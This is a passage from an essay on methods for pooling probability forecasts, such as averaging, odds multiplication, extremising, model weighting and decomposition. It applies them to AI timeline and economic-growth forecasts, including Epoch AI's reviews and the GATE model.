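Both groups thought the event very unlikely. Their average squared error was 0.895 and the spread was only 0.001, so averaging their forecasts gained almost nothing. The experts alone did better than any of the pooled forecasts.

To get the geometric mean of the odds for two forecasts, a forecaster converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds and takes the square root. This method gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100% than a plain average does. Extremising pushes a pooled probability further from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than one. Here the power was 1.5, which lowered a forecast that was already much too low.

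### When extremising works

Extremising has a good record elsewhere. Between 2011 and 2015, the research agency of the American intelligence services ran tournaments in which thousands of people forecast international events. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) introduced a pooling rule with one adjustable number and applied it to forecasts by more than 1,300 experts. According to *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, extremising gave the best results on these geopolitical questions.

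*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains why an average of forecasts tends to be too close to 50%. A forecaster who ought to say 97% can err upwards by at most three points but downwards by much more, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Taking the median avoids this problem. Each forecaster also moves towards 50% to allow for what they personally don't know, although the group as a whole may know it, and the median doesn't correct for that.

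Suppose two people both start at 50% and find independent clues, each of which justifies a forecast of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Anyone who had seen both clues would multiply the odds and arrive at 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. If both people had found the same clue, 70% would be right.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that, in its model, extremising a combined forecast (moving it towards 0 or 1) by a small amount is more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters have different amounts of information. This assumes that each forecaster uses their own information correctly. The LEAP panellists mostly made the same mistake, and extremising would have treated that shared error as independent confirmation.

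Moving away from 50% is also only a rough version of the method. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10% of days, so *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) counts a 40% forecast of rain there as more extreme than a 30% one, even though 40% is closer to 50%. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the pooled forecast should move up from 30%, not down towards zero.

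The starting probability makes a large difference to the olympiad forecasts. If both groups had started at 10% and then found independent evidence, their combined forecast would be about 2%. If they had started at 1%, it would be 18%, because both groups would have found reasons to raise the estimate. Rain forecasters can get a starting probability from a long record, but there was no comparable record for AI winning olympiads. The groups had also argued with each other for months, so their evidence was far from independent.

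### Halfway between two trends

Averaging can fail even when the truth lies between the extremes a forecaster considers, as it did in Todd's early forecasts, which were about halfway between the old rate of progress and the faster one.

For example, METR's time horizon grows 11-fold in two years if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four. The midpoint, measured in doublings, is 26-fold growth. That is too low by a factor of 2.4 if the fast trend continues and too high by the same factor if the slow one returns.

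The midpoint between the two trends is still a sensible answer for somebody who has to give one number. If the trends are equally likely, its expected squared error, measured in doublings, is half that of picking one of them by coin toss. But the forecaster thinks growth near the midpoint is unlikely, and a government planning for 26-fold growth would be badly prepared for either outcome.

A better forecast would give each trend its own probability and update it as results came in. After a year, the slow trend implies 1.7 doublings and the fast one implies 3. If a single model's measured horizon is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, a measurement of 3 doublings is about ten times more likely under the fast trend. A forecaster who started with even odds would then give the fast trend a 91% chance. A forecaster who had predicted a value halfway between the trends would know only that the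 forecast had been too low.

Todd also says he gave too little weight to a further acceleration. Two trends did not cover all the possibilities, and METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months is slightly faster than the four-month trend.

Pooling forecasts from different disciplines can produce a mistake that no individual forecaster made. If half of a panel expects business much as usual in 2030 and the other half expects AI to be doing most research, the median can be a moderate acceleration that nobody on the panel predicted.

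### Weighting rival models

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out which rule for pooling probabilities suits which situation. Averaging probabilities is right when one of several rival descriptions is true and nobody knows which. Multiplying odds suits independent evidence about a single question, provided the sources started from the same probability.

Epoch AI made a similar distinction in its 2023 review of AI timelines. Eight staff members weighted five models by how likely they thought each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right. The review then averaged the models' probabilities using those weights.

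| Model | How it works | Weight | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Estimates compute needed and when it becomes affordable | 0.50 | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | Treats past AI research as a series of failed attempts | 0.28 | 11% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | Uses the timing of past jumps in economic growth | 0.16 | 8% | After 2100 |
| Insights-based | Counts the discoveries still needed | 0.03 | 8% | After 3000 |
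| Whole brain emulation | Estimates when computers could simulate a brain | 0.03 | 25% | 2064 |
| Weighted average | | | 27% | 2089 |

The review treated judgment-based forecasts separately from the models. These forecasts came from a survey of AI researchers, the Metaculus community, a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety, and two individuals, Cotra and Karnofsky. Epoch AI assumed that the forecasters had already considered many kinds of evidence, so it pooled their forecasts with the geometric mean of the odds. The pooled median was 2045, which is 44 years earlier than the average of the models.

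The result for the models depends heavily on whose weights are used. Staff members gave biological anchors weights from 0.14 to 0.83. Applied to the table, the eight sets of staff weights give a chance of about 16% to 41% by 2050. According to the review, the choice of pooling method mattered even more than the weights, and the models did not all forecast quite the same event.

The average also assumes that one of the models is right. Events since 2020 suggest that all five may have forecast too slow a pace. Cotra's median of 2052 already looks too late, and the other models moved the average 37 years later. The models that ignored recent progress in AI used different methods from hers, but the errors did not cancel.

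Epoch AI also published a forecast in 2023 that linked several estimates instead of averaging complete models. It multiplied projected spending by the compute a dollar would buy and by gains from better algorithms, then compared the result with the compute that transformative AI might need. It estimated that requirement from how much text a judge would have to read to tell an AI's scientific writing from an expert's. The median date was 2029, which can't be scored yet but is 60 years earlier than the median from averaging the five models.

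### Joining models instead

Different disciplines could also supply different parts of one forecast. Acemoglu's formula is roughly the right structure for this. It multiplies the share of tasks AI can do, the fraction of those that firms automate, and the cost saving. Trend extrapolators could forecast how the share of tasks grows. Sociotechnical scholars could estimate how long firms take to use a new ability, with a short lag for software and a much longer one for medicine. Economists could estimate the cost saving and how much the tasks that aren't automated limit output. Security analysts could estimate how likely governments are to slow AI development, and the forecaster would run the calculation once for each political response.

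Suppose AI could do 50% of tasks, firms had automated 30% of those, and automation saved 20% on them. The gain would be 3%. If there were a one in four chance of restrictions that reduced the gain to 1%, the expected gain would be 2.5%, but a forecaster should report both cases as well as the average.

Outsiders can check each part of such a forecast separately. New capability measurements come out every few months and surveys of business use come out regularly, so if the forecast goes wrong, outsiders can see which part failed. They could not learn this from a panel's median date for transformative AI.

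Errors multiply. If all three numbers are 20% too low, the answer is 49% too low. If the errors are independent and typically about 20% in either direction, the answer will typically be off by a factor of about 1.4. Cotra's errors ran in the same direction, which is more damaging.

The connections between the parts are weak too. METR's curve covers mostly software tasks, but the formula's input is a share of all work, including nursing and negotiation. Nobody has a reliable way to convert one into the other. AI's economic effects also influence its development, because higher output pays for more computers and job losses could provoke restrictions.

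### GATE, a partial attempt

In March 2025 Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which joins two of these disciplines. In *GATE* (2025), spending on chips and research produces effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

The model connects engineering and economics in useful detail. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised it for distinguishing better chips, which improve only newly installed computers, from better software, which improves all of them. To his knowledge, no earlier economic model had included this distinction.

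Its default numbers are much less plausible. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the economy grows 23% in 2027 in the default run, which they consider extremely unlikely. The run also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. They compare this with the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate project.

They tried three changes to make the results more realistic. In the first, companies captured only part of the value of their research. In the second, investors were unsure how much work AI would ever automate. In the third, workers could not move to other tasks. The first two together reduced initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three, the economy still grew 12% a year once AI could automate 40% of tasks.

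Potlogea and Ho don't know which missing feature explains the gap between their model and actual investment, and they worry that adding more bottlenecks would amount to forcing the model to give the answer they wanted. Any model that combines disciplines has this problem when there are few outcomes to test it against, because a modeller can nearly always find another part to adjust.

One likely cause is that GATE has a single imaginary planner who chooses all investment for the good of everybody. Real companies compete, hold back products and respond to prices. The model also leaves out:

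- the time firms need to reorganise around AI
- the supply of data and the robots needed for physical work
- new kinds of jobs that automation might create
- any forecast of what governments will do, though a user can impose a tax or a cap on training runs by hand

Golub adds that GATE leaves out harms such as political instability and loss of control over weapons, and that it assumes how well people and AI work together stays constant, though this will probably change as AI improves. In effect, the model has no sociotechnical or security part.

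Some omissions probably lower GATE's growth forecasts instead. The model has no progress in technologies other than AI, and adding it would probably speed up growth. Some AI researchers call the model far too conservative because it rules out rapid improvement in software alone. Potlogea and Ho take some comfort from criticism on both sides, but this is weak support, since people could criticise Todd's halfway forecasts from both sides just as easily.

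Potlogea and Ho present GATE's results as qualitative insights rather than precise predictions. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI says it would still need to calibrate the model with real-world data. GATE's most useful result may be that growth can accelerate greatly without full automation, but even that depends on there being no delay between AI becoming able to do a task and being used for it.

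### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

Joining models assumes that people forecast the parts better than the whole. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested this by giving some of their 151 participants a question in parts and the others the whole question. Splitting the question helped, especially when people knew little about the subject.

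*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) found that splitting an estimate into parts helps on some questions and hurts on others. The 280 participants estimated quantities such as the number of car accidents a year in the United States. Direct guesses were off by a factor of 93 on average, while estimates built from parts were off by a factor of 1.9. Splitting helped on five of the six questions with very large answers but made estimates worse on three of the four with small answers. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants, it increased the typical error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47.

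They conclude that splitting an estimate into parts helps when the quantity is extreme and very uncertain, provided that people can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole and the errors in the parts don't run in the same direction.

By this standard, forecasting AI's effect on growth in 2040 is a good candidate for combining disciplines, since published forecasts differ more than 400-fold. Forecasting METR's time horizon one year ahead is a poor candidate because it already has a trend line, and splitting the forecast into compute, algorithms and training data would replace one fairly good number with three uncertain ones.

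More recently, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an AI answer three to five smaller questions before each of 500 forecasts. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The improvement appeared in 94.4% of random resamples of the data, just short of the usual 95% standard. The AI also had extra research, some of it two days newer, so the gain may have come from better information.

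niplav (2024), a blogger, tested the riskier method of multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities. Critics say this makes events look too unlikely, since forecasters tend to list many steps and overlook other routes to the same result. On 100 questions, however, GPT-4 did clearly better when it multiplied. Its average score was equivalent to giving the actual outcome an 81% chance every time, against 64% when it answered directly. niplav had expected the opposite, and suspects that the steps made the model think harder. The instructions for direct answers had allowed no explanation at all.

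None of these experiments asked specialists from different disciplines to supply different parts, so the case for joining disciplines rests on analogy. The closest evidence for the political part comes from *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024). In April 2019, its 96 participants forecast three decisions, including whether Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. They then estimated how likely success would have to be before she acted, and how likely she thought it was.

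About 30% of the direct forecasts contradicted the same person's answers about the parts. For example, someone might forecast that May would call an election but say that May thought her chances were too low to risk one. Nearly 64% of participants contradicted themselves at least once, and few of them corrected the original forecast after thinking about the parts. A security analyst could make the same mistake by forecasting that China will sabotage an American AI project without asking how close Chinese leaders think the project is to superintelligence.
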